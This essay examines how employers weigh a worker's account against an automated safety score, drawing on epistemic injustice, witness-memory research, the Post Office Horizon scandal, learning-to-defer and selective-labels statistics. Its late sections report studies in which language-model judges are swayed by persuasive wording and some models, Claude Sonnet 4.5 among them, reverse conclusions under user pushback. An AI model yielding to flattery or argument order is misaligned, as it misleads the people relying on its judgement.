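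In most cases the philosophical dispute makes little practical difference, since both managers should check the maintenance log. They disagree only when there is no such record to check, in which case one accepts that children ran out and the other suspends judgement. What an employer may do to a worker while judgement is suspended is a moral question, as is whether she has a claim to be heard when nothing she says could change the result.

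### When a score lowers someone's credibility

Both theories assume that the hearer weighs the speaker's word fairly. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes one way this fails, *testimonial injustice*, in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. One of her main examples is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury disbelieves despite good evidence that he is innocent. He loses his freedom, and Fricker argues that the jury also wrongs him as someone who knows things and can tell others about them.

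Giorgia Pozzi's *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023) applies the idea to software used in prescription drug monitoring programmes, which track patients' prescriptions for drugs such as opioids. Some of these programmes use machine learning to give each patient a risk score. When the score conflicts with a patient's account of which drugs she has taken and why, her doctor is inclined to trust the score, because it looks neutral and the patient has something to gain. Pozzi argues that such systems can silence patients and undermine their credibility without a valid moral or epistemic justification.

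A patient might, for example, have prescriptions from four doctors because she moved house three times. Software could flag this as a sign of misuse. She would be the best person to correct the mistake, but her score would already have made her account less credible.

This may not be the injustice Fricker had in mind. Her jurors were prejudiced against a kind of person, but a doctor can defer to a score without being prejudiced against anyone. If the score predicted misuse better than patients' own statements did, some deference would be reasonable. Pozzi's conclusion is also cautious. In *Further remarks on testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023), a response to commentaries, she describes her claim as one about what these programmes "could" do, which is inflict a testimonial injustice. Her argument is philosophical and doesn't measure how often doctors behave this way.

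The argument is strongest when people use a score that is good evidence on one point to settle another. The delivery driver's score is fairly good evidence that she braked hard more often than usual, but it is no evidence about whether her explanation is true. If her manager disbelieves her because he thinks low scorers always have an excuse, he is using the five braking flags twice, first to accuse her and then to reject her defence. This is a mistake even if he is not prejudiced.

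An experiment on workplace accidents suggests how much a bad record can influence people's judgement. MacLean, Gabbert and Hope (2019), in *The Self-Administered Witness Interview Tool (SAW-IT)*, showed students a 78-second video of a forklift truck in a lumber yard. The truck and some pedestrians approach a crossing where stacks of timber hide them from each other, and the video ends with a bloodied helmet on the ground. Each student then read a file about the driver, in which he either had a clean record or was held responsible for a near miss and two earlier incidents that had injured three employees. Later the students wrote a report and divided 100 per cent of the cause among the factors they thought had contributed.

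Students who had read the clean file put 27 per cent of the cause on the driver and 33 per cent on the pedestrians. Those who had read the bad file put 47 per cent on the driver and 18 per cent on the pedestrians. They had all watched the same video, and neither file contained anything about the accident.

The researchers dropped 49 of their 153 participants for rating the driver's history as safe when the file was bad, or the reverse. This weakens the random assignment, although the significant results held up when they included everyone and grouped them by how they had rated the driver. Two earlier incidents are also some evidence about a driver, so part of the shift may be justified. But the students were acting as witnesses, and an investigator who reads their reports and then looks up the driver's record would unknowingly count that record twice.

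### The worker's interest in the outcome

A worker has a stake in her own account, which is a reason to trust it somewhat less. A driver who faces dismissal would want to say that children ran out whether or not they did. Hume listed a witness's interest in what they affirm among the ordinary grounds for suspicion, and he was surely right.

Some parts of her account deserve more trust than others. If no footage exists, her claim about the children is the weakest part, because she could safely make it whether or not it was true. The brake report is stronger even before anyone checks it, provided she expects the employer to look, because a driver who invented one could easily be caught. Her claim about the scanner is harder to judge. People seldom make up things that count against them, and she has admitted to handling a device at the wheel. But a driver who was on her phone might well admit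 to something less serious instead.

Other people in the review also have a stake in its outcome. The vendor wants its customers to trust the flags. If the manager judging the case received the brake report and did nothing, finding the driver at fault would excuse her own failure. A reviewer who gives the driver's account less weight because the driver has a stake in the outcome should do the same with the vendor's and the manager's.

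People with a stake in the outcome can also say less. MacLean and colleagues warn that workers may be reluctant to describe an incident in detail if it could harm their employment, or if they or a close colleague were partly responsible. They suggest that investigators tell witnesses, when it is true, that nobody will use the information to impose penalties. Aviation reporting schemes use a similar idea. In a disciplinary review an employer usually can't make that promise, so honest and dishonest drivers alike are likely to give short, guarded accounts.

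### What people remember and how to ask them

Honest people also misremember, which matters in workplace investigations because much of the evidence comes from what people say. MacLean and colleagues cite an unpublished survey of 186 Canadian investigators, who estimated that workers' testimony made up about 60 per cent of the evidence they collected.

Memory fades quickly and absorbs things that people hear afterwards. In the rail industry, a driver who misses a signal may write a report at the end of the shift, have a first interview within 24 hours and give a full one within a week or so. The delivery driver is in a worse position because her review began when her score fell below the threshold, which could be weeks after the first flag, and hard braking isn't memorable for someone who drives all day. She may not know how many of the five braking events happened near the school.

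Psychologists developed the *cognitive interview* to help witnesses remember more. The interviewer asks them to return to the scene in their minds, report everything they can and not guess. The *self-administered interview* is a written version that police can hand to many witnesses at once, and MacLean and colleagues adapted it for workplaces. In their version, witnesses first think back to what they were sensing and experiencing, then write down everything they remember from before, during and after the incident, and then sketch the scene. A checklist then prompts them about equipment, documents, working conditions and people, and they can add whatever it brings to mind.

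The students in the forklift experiment used either this form or an ordinary one, modelled on the report form of an international company in construction. The average report contained:

| | Ordinary form | Structured form |
|---|---|---|
| Correct details | 14.3 | 20.0 |
| Incorrect details | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Details that were not in the video | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Opinions | 4.0 | 10.9 |
| Accuracy, leaving out opinions | 85% | 85% |

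The structured form produced about 40 per cent more correct details at the same accuracy, and the small rise in errors could have been due to chance. Correct details about equipment rose from 2.2 to 4.1, and correct details about the surroundings rose from 2.2 to 3.6. A safety index tends to leave out both kinds of detail. Students who used the structured form also attributed less of the cause to the people involved and more to other factors, though this difference was only just statistically significant.

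Opinions nearly tripled, which is a drawback. Across both forms, opinions and invented details about the driver mostly made him look unsafe. A reviewer has to separate judgements such as "he was driving too fast" from descriptions of what the truck did.

Other research suggests that the small rise in errors is typical. Horry et al. (2020) report that both the self-administered interview and the cognitive interview typically increase incorrect details along with correct ones. The share of correct details can stay the same while the number of mistakes grows. So a manager who treats one wrong detail as proof of lying will tend to disbelieve the people who said the most.

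Managers may also be suspicious of a worker who mentions something new at a second meeting. Odinot, Memon and colleagues interviewed witnesses twice with the cognitive interview and found that the second interview added new details with little loss of overall accuracy. They concluded that witnesses are unlikely to report everything they remember in one interview, even an exhaustive one. If the delivery driver mentions the brakes only at the second meeting, the delay alone is weak evidence that she made up the detail.

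It is less clear whether a better form can protect witnesses from the influence of a driver's bad record. The abstract of the forklift study reports that neither form did, but the paper notes that, after exclusions, the sample was too small to test whether the structured form reduced the effect. It is safer to take the account before the witness hears about anyone's record. Likewise, a driver could describe her week in her own words before going through the flags one by one with the footage.

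A manager can't use these figures to decide how far to trust the delivery driver. The 85 per cent measures how accurately the students remembered, assuming they were honest. They were bystanders with nothing to lose, and they wrote their reports minutes after watching a video. An accused driver knows far more about what she was doing, but she also has far more reason to distort her account.

### Work as planned and work as done

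An employer can also learn about the job itself from a worker's account. Safety researchers distinguish between how people think a job should go and how it actually goes. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can we ever imagine how work is done?*, calls these *work as imagined* and *work as done*, and traces the distinction to French ergonomics in the 1950s.

Work as imagined includes every plan and procedure. Whoever planned the delivery driver's route imagined that she would park, scan the parcel, walk to the door and drive on. Planners usually work in advance and somewhere else, without up-to-date knowledge of the job. They don't know that a skip is blocking the loading bay or that the scanner takes two attempts to read a wet label. The driver makes up the lost time where she can, perhaps by scanning the next parcel while the van is still rolling to a stop.

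Hollnagel regrets that organisations feel obliged to find out how people really work after something has gone wrong, but hardly ever when things go right. A safety index worsens this imbalance because it mostly records departures from the plan. It can show that a delivery driver handled a device twice, but she can tell her manager that everyone on the route does it every day, and why. If that is true, disciplining her won't remove the danger.

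"Everyone does it" is also a common excuse, and looking at a scanner while rolling past a school is dangerous however many people do it. Hollnagel rejects both forcing the work to match the plan and rewriting the plan to match the work, since conditions keep changing. He prefers to find out what shapes the work and keep its variation within acceptable limits. *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, by Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, similarly presents the two ideas as a way to compare expectations with practice, without insisting that either is right. The driver's explanation may therefore be a good reason to change the route but only a partial excuse for what she did.

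What the driver tells her manager also differs from work as done. Patient Safety Learning's *Reflection on the varieties of human work* describes how Steven Shorrock, another safety specialist, adds *work as disclosed* to the list. People choose what to disclose according to who is listening. The driver's description of her round is probably closer to the truth than the route plan, but she will leave out shortcuts that could get her or her colleagues into trouble. Hollnagel advises getting out from behind the desk. A manager who spent a morning in the van would soon see whether the route leaves time to park and scan.

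### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office scandal is the best-known case of an organisation believing computer records over people's testimony. Subpostmasters run local post offices, usually as independent businesspeople. Their branches used Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, and many of the shortfalls it showed did not exist. According to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence. Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024.

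Some of the accused had said at the time that the software was at fault. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for them, told the House of Lords about a woman who defended herself in court. She argued that the computer was wrong and explained why, but the judge "dismissed her completely out of hand", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Lord Beamish contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*.

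She challenged the measurement, and she had the strongest possible interest in doing so. A thief would have said the same thing, so discounting a person's account because of their interest can't settle whether it is true. Their interest is a reason to check the account, but in the Horizon cases it was treated as a reason not to check.

The rise in convictions was itself a warning. Mayer Brown counts only 90 in the 11 years before 1999, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. That is about 8 a year, compared with more than 50 a year afterwards. The rise didn't prove that Horizon was faulty, because better software might have exposed thefts that earlier methods missed. But someone should have found out whether subpostmasters had become several times more dishonest, the Post Office had become much better at catching them, or the computer was wrong. An employer whose phone flags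 triple in the month after a software update faces the same question on a smaller scale.

English law made the subpostmasters' position harder. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly. Its repeal took effect in 2000 (Law Society of Ireland, *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*). Since then, courts have presumed under the common law that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). A defendant can rebut this presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that she is unlikely to have the evidence without access to the system.

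There is a case for some presumption of this kind, because computers now produce a great deal of undisputed evidence and, as the ministry noted, requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked could slow trials. But other countries require more. In March 2026, Lord Arbuthnot summarised a minister's letter to the Lords, which said that in France digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, that German systems must meet formal test protocols, and that India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot remarked that criminal justice there had "not ground to a halt", according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

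The ministry called for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, and Parliament had still not abolished it when the Lords debated it on 10 March 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to remove it. Under her amendment, courts could still have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but would otherwise have had to be reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister. Arbuthnot understood that the minister was determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. The presumption therefore remained, and any improvement would have to come from court rules and prosecution guidance. Arbuthnot also asked for changes to the rules for civil cases.

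Horizon is one case, famous because the computer was wrong, so it can't show how often workers who blame a system are right. Camera footage is better evidence than a ledger because a driver and her manager can watch it together and see a scanner. A workplace review also isn't a criminal trial, and no presumption requires a manager to believe a safety index.

Many managers may nevertheless treat a score as correct until the worker proves otherwise, without noticing that they are doing so. In the March debate, Parallel Parliament records, Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a glitch could make their case "without having proper access to the system". The delivery driver has the same difficulty, because her employer holds both the footage that would show the scanner and the log that would show her brake report.

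## Whether a system can weigh what it has no data on

The delivery driver's brake report is in a maintenance log that her employer's scoring software does not read, so changing the formula's weights cannot make her score reflect it. This is obvious when the formula subtracts points from 100, but less so when the software has learned from millions of trips, or when a language model can read her account and ask her about it. The same short argument covers all three, and most of the disagreement is about how far it applies.

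### The argument

1. A system's output about a case depends only on the inputs it receives about that case and on its design and training.
2. Some facts that bear on the decision are unrecorded, so they are neither among the inputs nor inferable from them.
3. Therefore the output cannot vary with those facts.

Two drivers with the same flags, miles and routes get the same score, even if only one of them reported faulty brakes. Some systems are partly random, and a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, but that variation has nothing to do with the brakes. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about emergency-room patients with identical records. No function of the records can tell these patients apart, though a doctor who examines them sometimes can.

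The argument is valid but limited. It doesn't show that the score is inaccurate or that a manager would decide better. It also applies to people. A manager who looks only at the score and the seven flags has the same inputs as the software. She might remember that there is a school on that street, but that knowledge would come from outside the data. If she knows nothing beyond the dashboard and asks nobody, she can't take account of the brakes either, however long she spends on the case.

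### Averages and particular cases

Statistical notation can express the difference between what the software can estimate and what the driver wants her manager to consider. Let Y be 1 if a hard stop was justified and 0 if it wasn't. Let X be everything the system recorded about the stop, and U the relevant facts it did not record. The best estimate from the record alone is E[Y|X], the average of Y over all stops with that record. Someone who also knows U can use E[Y|X,U], the average of Y over stops with the same X and U.

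Suppose 100 hard stops have identical records. In 25 of them somebody ran into the road, and 24 of those stops were justified. In the other 75 nobody did, and 6 were justified for some other reason. The probability that a stop was justified given its record, E[Y|X], is 30 per cent for all 100. The probability given both the record and whether somebody ran into the road, E[Y|X,U], is 96 per cent if somebody did and 8 per cent if nobody did.

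The 30 per cent figure is exactly right for the hundred stops taken together, and better software working from the same record could not improve on it. The 96 per cent figure is also an average, since one of those 25 drivers braked harder than she needed to, but it covers only stops that share the fact the driver is asking her manager to consider.

### Proxies, discounts and deferral

Recorded data may indirectly capture a fact that was not itself recorded. A tracker logs time and place, so software could learn that hard braking outside a school at half past three is usually justified. Longer stopping distances might reveal worn brakes. If such a proxy captures the fact completely, the system effectively has data on it, and the argument does not apply.

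Most proxies capture only part of what a system has no data on. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) measured how much accuracy a house-price model lost when they hid some features from it. Adding back the type of heating improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, because other features already carried most of that information, while adding back a rating of the house's materials improved it by 6.2 points. The school at half past three is probably more like the materials than the heating. It raises the average for every stop on that street, and a driver who braked late because she was looking at her scanner benefits from that higher average as much as one who braked for a child.

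An employer could also allow for good excuses by discounting every flag equally. If 30 per cent of hard-braking flags are justified, it could count each one as seven-tenths of a flag. This works well for estimating how many collisions a fleet will have, but it gives every driver the same discount, whatever their reasons for braking. If all five of the delivery driver's braking flags were justified, none should count against her, but the discounted total would still be 3.5, the same as for a colleague who braked carelessly five times.

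A system can report that it is unsure about a case or pass the case to a person instead of deciding it. Researchers call the second option *learning to defer*. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) traces the idea to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. It describes a policy that either uses its own prediction or hands the case to an expert. Asking the expert is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the expert's fee.

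Suppose a wrong decision costs £1,000 and a review costs £50. For one kind of case the software is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and a reviewer who talks to the driver is wrong 8 per cent of the time. A review then saves £120 in expected errors, so the system should defer. For another kind the error rates are 3 and 2 per cent, a review saves £10, and the system should decide alone. (The result depends on whose costs go into the £1,000. An employer that counts the price of replacing a driver, but not what the driver loses, will defer too seldom.)

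This partly solves the problem, because a system can learn that people tend to have information it lacks about a certain kind of case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the method so that the system also chooses what information to give the expert. It could learn, for example, to send a run of braking flags to the workshop manager along with the van's maintenance log.

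But the system makes that choice before it has the information. It can learn that maintenance logs often matter, but it can't learn from her flags that this van's log contains a brake report. It therefore treats all cases with the same record alike, and the dangerous ones are those in which its confidence is high. If only 2 per cent of phone flags are caused by parcel scanners, a well-calibrated system will put the probability that the delivery driver was holding a phone at 98 per cent, so it will have no reason to defer, even though she was holding a scanner.

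Such a system is also hard to train. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) notes that the standard method uses the correct answer for each past case and a record of whether each available expert got it right. Few employers know which of last year's hard stops were justified, let alone which managers would have judged them correctly.

### What an account does to the probability

The objection that concedes the most to the argument is that the driver's account can itself become data, since an employer could add a text box to its software for her explanation. This is true, but the software would then record only that she said children ran out, not whether they did. How much her statement should change a reviewer's mind depends on who else would have said the same thing.

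Suppose 1,000 drivers each have one hard-braking flag, and 30 per cent of them, or 300, braked for a good reason. If 90 per cent of those 300 say that somebody ran into the road, and 30 per cent of the other 700 say the same, then 270 drivers with a good reason and 210 without one give this account. Of these 480 drivers, 56 per cent braked for a good reason.

Suppose the reviewer asks for details that someone could check, such as the time, the side of the road and who else was there. If justified drivers supply them as often as before, but only 5 per cent of the others do, the probability that the driver was justified rises to 89 per cent. If every driver would give the same account whatever happened, it stays at 30 per cent.

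| Unjustified drivers who give the account | Justified drivers giving it | Others giving it | Probability that the braking was justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 210 | 56% |
| 5% | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| 90% | 270 | 630 | 30% |

The value of an account comes from the gap between the two groups. A drop-down menu with an option for "pedestrian in road" would soon become worthless, because every driver would learn to choose it. Asking for details preserves this gap only as long as somebody checks them now and then. Once drivers discover that nobody does, the 5 per cent will gradually rise.

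The same arithmetic can count heavily against a driver who says nothing. With the figures in the table's first row, 30 justified drivers and 490 others stay silent, so a silent driver has only a 6 per cent chance of having been justified. But that assumes nearly every driver with a good reason speaks up. If half of them keep quiet because the meeting might end in discipline, the chance rises to 23 per cent, not far below the 30 per cent the reviewer started with. It is therefore a mistake for a reviewer to hold silence against drivers who have reason to fear the meeting.

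These percentages are invented, and an employer won't know its own figures. It could estimate them by checking a sample of accounts, including some that sounded unconvincing, against footage and logs.

### Testing whether people know something the data lack

If the argument is right, people should sometimes be able to tell apart cases that software can't. Comparing their accuracy with the software's is a poor test of this, because a person can have extra information and still make poor use of the information the software also has. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an outcome that is the sum of a recorded factor, an unrecorded factor and some noise. An algorithm measures the recorded factor precisely. An expert sees both factors but notices only whether each is high or low. The algorithm can be much more accurate overall, even though the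 expert has information it can't access.

One test can show whether an expert knows something that isn't in the record, regardless of whether she or the system is more accurate. It takes pairs of cases with identical records and randomly swaps the expert's decisions within each pair. If she used only the record, the swaps should make no difference on average, because the two cases looked the same to her. If the swaps usually make her decisions worse, she must have known something that wasn't in the record.

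The researchers applied this to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score with nine inputs, is meant to help doctors decide whom to admit. The doctors admitted 86 per cent of the patients, and their decision was right in 55 per cent of cases, judged by whether the patient needed urgent treatment, died or had to come back within 30 days. Admitting everyone who scored above 7 would have been right in 79 per cent of cases, but it would have missed about a quarter of the patients who needed admission, while the doctors missed about 1 per cent. A more cautious rule, admitting everyone who scored above 1, was still right more often than the doctors, in 60 per cent of cases, and missed only 2 per cent of the patients who needed admission.

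The doctors still knew something that the score did not reflect. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions changed the number of errors in 44 pairs and made the doctors' record worse in 42 of those. If the doctors had no extra information, swapping should have made it worse in only about 22. None of 1,000 randomly swapped versions had fewer errors than the doctors' actual decisions. The doctors may have known, for example, whether a patient took blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and are not an input to the score.

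An employer could run the same test on its managers. It would need pairs of flags with the same record, the manager's decision on each, and a later finding, from footage or a log, on whether the driver was justified. If swapping the decisions within each pair made no difference to how well they matched the findings, the managers' reviews would add nothing to the data, at least on that question. Alur and colleagues warn against concluding from such a result that the task should be automated, since there may be other reasons to want a person to decide. It would be more practical for the employer to find out whether the managers had been talking to the drivers.

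The test shows that people add something, but not in which cases. In the 2024 study, the nine inputs split 2,893 patients into 669 groups with identical records. Most groups had only a handful of members, too few to tell which groups the doctors judged well. Alur and colleagues therefore grouped patients whom no simple model could usefully tell apart, which reduced more than 5,000 possible combinations of characteristics to seven groups. A hospital can then ask for a doctor's judgement in the groups where it has helped and rely on the score elsewhere. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) similarly found that algorithms often beat people on average, but human judgement still improved predictions for some cases that could be identified in advance.

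Managers may also need help seeing what the software is missing. Holstein and colleagues cite interviews in which staff who screen calls to a child-abuse hotline were unsure what information their risk model had. A manager could easily assume that a safety index already includes the maintenance log.

In one experiment, 664 people predicted house prices with the help of a model. They saw eight features of each house, three of which the model lacked. They practised on 12 houses, learning the true price each time, and then predicted 12 more without feedback. One group got no explanation of what the model lacked, another got a single notice at the start, and the third got the same notice plus a reminder with every house.

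People in all three groups outperformed the model alone by an average of about $17,800 per house. The reminders led experienced participants to rely more on a combination of the model's figure and the missing features, but Holstein and colleagues found that neither kind of prompt significantly improved accuracy. Among less experienced people, the single notice at the start made predictions worse. Merely telling a manager that "the score doesn't include everything" may therefore do little good, and could do harm if she doesn't know what it leaves out or how much that matters.

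House prices are an easy case because the missing features were shown on the screen, nobody disputed them, and participants learned the right answer during practice. In a safety review, the missing fact usually comes from the person under review, and a manager who believes it may never find out whether she was right.

### Workers who disappear from the data

If an employer wrongly keeps a driver, she goes on producing data, and more flags or a collision may eventually show the mistake. If it wrongly dismisses her, its records will never show the mistake because she produces no more data. An employer can therefore tighten its threshold for dismissal after each bad collision, but no comparable event will prompt it to loosen the threshold.

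Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes are known. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the data contain no known outcomes for some kinds of people. If an employer dismisses everyone who scores below 60, a model trained on the remaining drivers can only estimate how someone at 55 would have driven by extrapolating from those who scored 60 or higher. The model's confidence doesn't make that estimate reliable, because nobody can check its accuracy on people whose outcomes are missing.

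Exceptions distort the data in a different way. Suppose 50 drivers score below 60 and managers keep the 10 who had good explanations. If nine of them drive safely the next year, a model trained on their records would predict that low scorers are mostly safe. The other 40 had no such explanation, but the model has no data on explanations. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden factors makes predictions inaccurate and evaluations misleading. An employer could test its software on its own past records, get an impressive result, and still not know how accurate the software is for the people it would remove.

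Statistical methods can reduce the problem, but they can't supply the missing information. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) compared five methods while varying how strongly hidden factors affected the outcome, and all five became less accurate as those factors mattered more. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible answers when decision-makers may have used unrecorded information. Getting a single answer requires assuming that the recorded data account for which outcomes are missing. The emergency-room study largely avoided the difficulty because the researchers could see whether patients the doctors sent home came back. Employers seldom see how a dismissed driver does in her next job.

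### Language models that read accounts and ask questions

A language model can take the driver's account in her own words. It could extract three claims from "kids ran out by the school, it was a new route and I'd already told them about the brakes" and suggest where to check each one. It could also ask how many of the five stops happened near the school, which she hasn't said. A scoring formula can do far less. The argument is weaker in practice because a system that asks questions can get facts it didn't have.

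However, models often respond without requesting missing information. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, studied 5,000 real requests to a commercial AI assistant, over half of which lacked critical information. The models they tested produced a follow-up question in fewer than 11 per cent of those cases, and larger models did not clearly do better. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise an ambiguous question when told to classify it but rarely requested clarification when they had to answer it, so noticing the gap may not be the main difficulty. Such requests were even rarer when the models were given background documents. If an employer loads a driver's whole file into such a system, the system might therefore put fewer questions to the driver.

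Telling a model to ask for missing information helps somewhat. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), reasoning models prompted to do so still asked only about half the time when given incomplete problems, though their questions were usually the right ones. Training helps much more. Zhang and colleagues used a method that rewards each useful question, and their model sought the missing information in over 88 per cent of vague requests, without asking needless questions when a request was complete. Training therefore seems able to correct much of the failure to ask.

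The test most similar to a safety review concerns unemployment benefit, where an official may have to decide whether an employer dismissed someone for misconduct. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department to write cases that were clearly eligible, clearly ineligible or impossible to decide without more facts. When facts were missing, four leading AI platforms with access to the statute and official guidance correctly called the case inconclusive only 15 per cent of the time on average, and otherwise mostly decided it anyway. More elaborate prompts made them more cautious, but then they also refused to decide clear cases.

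The researchers got much better results by changing the order of the work. Their method first lists the facts that the law requires, then checks which of them are in the file. It allows a decision only if all of them are there, and otherwise identifies what is missing. The method was right in 89 per cent of cases. Afane and colleagues point to Michigan, where an automated system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of benefit fraud without adequate evidence, and many had wages or tax refunds seized before the errors came to light.

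A checklist for hard braking might include the footage, the maintenance log, the scanner's records and any recent change of route. Those items would have covered all of the delivery driver's points. But they include only what somebody thought of beforehand, so they would miss a skip that blocks the loading bay and forces drivers to stop on a bend. To catch that, the checklist would need an open question, such as whether there is anything else the reviewer should know, which a language model could also be used to ask.

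### Whether a language model can tell who is lying

Suppose the driver answers every question and no footage survives. Software that could detect lies from her words would be useful here, and researchers have tried to build it for 25 years. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results from 3,653 models and estimated their accuracy at 74.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Large language models did slightly worse than simpler statistical methods.

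Even this figure is probably too high for a workplace. Only about one in eight of the research reports used statements that someone could fully verify, and the most common subject was fake reviews. Accuracy fell by nearly 5 points when researchers tested a model on a different dataset, and some models have done no better than chance on a new kind of lie.

The review's literature search ended in March 2025, but later results are no better. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) collected 39,200 judgements from four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 700 true and false statements. The models were right about 54.5 per cent of the time, much like people. Giving them the literature on one of seven theories of deception did not change their accuracy, but it greatly changed how often they judged statements true. With the *verifiability approach*, which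 holds that honest people offer details that others could check, the models judged 32 per cent of statements true. With *truth-default theory*, which holds that people are mostly honest and mostly believe each other, they judged 88 per cent true. An employer that chose between these theories would in effect be choosing how suspicious the reviewer is, without making it better at spotting lies.

The braking example shows how little such accuracy helps. Suppose a method is equally good at recognising true and false accounts, and it classifies the driver's account as true. If the probability that she was justified starts at 30 per cent, a method with 54.5 per cent accuracy raises it to 34 per cent. Checkable details, which Loconte and colleagues found to be 59.7 per cent accurate as a sign of honesty, raise it to 39 per cent. The pooled accuracy of 74.4 per cent raises it to 55 per cent. These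 are all well below the 89 per cent in the earlier example, which depends on unjustified drivers expecting somebody to check.

Newer models may improve on these results, but there is reason to doubt that they will improve much. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found no notable gain from larger models, and a short written account may not contain enough evidence of whether it is true. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar point about witnesses, whose credibility often can't be inferred from the case documents. It adds that a transcript lacks the witness's demeanour, but this point is weaker because people who can see a witness are also poor at detecting lies. A manager's advantage over the software is that she can go to the workshop and ask about the brakes.

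### Persuasive wording

An account may also sway a model for the wrong reasons. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all 14 language models tested as judges gave inflated marks to incorrect maths solutions when researchers added persuasive language. Filtering out flattery and emotional appeals wouldn't solve this. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judged images alongside an explanation, and found that the amount of persuasive rhetoric in an explanation did not predict how far it misled them.

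Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied cases with no agreed right answer. They took 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, had four language models write arguments for both sides, and gave opposing arguments to 20 set-ups of models acting as judge. Stronger advocates won between 58 and about 70 per cent of the time on average, depending on the judge, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the advocate's quality made no difference. Some of this effect is appropriate, because a judge should respond to a better argument. Reversing the order in which the judge read the two sides also changed the result in between 11 and 58 per cent of trials, which is harder to justify.

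A driver who contests an automated decision is usually the only one arguing, so one-sided tests are closer to her situation. When the large closed models first decided a case without arguments and then read an argument for the opposite side, they changed their conclusion in only 7 to 19 per cent of cases, while most other models did so far more often. But when its own earlier answer was part of the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its conclusion in more than half of cases. Suttle and Lillis describe this as a continuing problem of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. An automated appeal could easily take the same form, with the driver replying to the system's first decision.

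A clever speech does not always help the person who gives it. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) asked 20 models to play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. For most models, 70 to 80 per cent of verdicts stayed the same. On average, the statement made verdicts harsher for 15 of the 20 models. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt. Whether the defendant's background suited the juror's politics affected verdicts more consistently than emotion or remorse did.

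Wu had given the models political profiles and told them to act as jurors, so a neutral reviewer might behave differently. The study also had no correct verdicts to compare against, so it can't show which changes were mistakes. But its results should worry a driver who apologises for handling her scanner. The apology has no bearing on whether children ran out, yet a human or automated reviewer may still count it against her on that point.

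Any driver can now use a language model to turn a few notes into a fluent explanation, which helps people who write badly or work in a second language. But this means reviewers can infer little from an account's fluency, and perhaps they never could.

### Reading, checking and excusing

These results look less contradictory once an employer separates three jobs that reviews often combine. One is reading the driver's account to work out what she claims and what she has left out. Language models can already do much of this if someone has trained or instructed them to ask.

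Checking her claims means comparing them with something other than her own words. Software may do this better than a busy manager if it has the right records. It could compare the time of each phone flag with the scanner's log, and a parcel scan within a second of each flag would strongly support her account. If the employer connected its separate maintenance system, the software could also search her van's log and weigh any brake report it found there. But if she told the mechanic about the brakes in person and he wrote nothing down, someone has to ask him, and he has his own reasons to be careful about what he says he remembers.

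More data won't settle what the driver's account excuses. Even if every claim checks out, and she did handle a scanner in a rolling van because her route left her no time to park, somebody still has to decide how much of the blame is hers and how much belongs to whoever planned the route. A model could predict a decision from what managers decided in similar cases, but that would be another average, and it would repeat any omissions in their reviews. The employer needs a person who can defend the standard to the driver and change it if it is wrong. That person may also have to conclude that the warning should go to the supervisor who read the brake report and sent the van out anyway.

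## Whether a score alone can justify acting against one worker

An employer could accept that its software misses some facts and still argue that a high enough probability of fault is enough to justify acting against a worker, because managers and courts act on uncertain evidence every day. Philosophers have tested this argument on cases where guilt is very probable and punishment still seems wrong.

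### The forklift count

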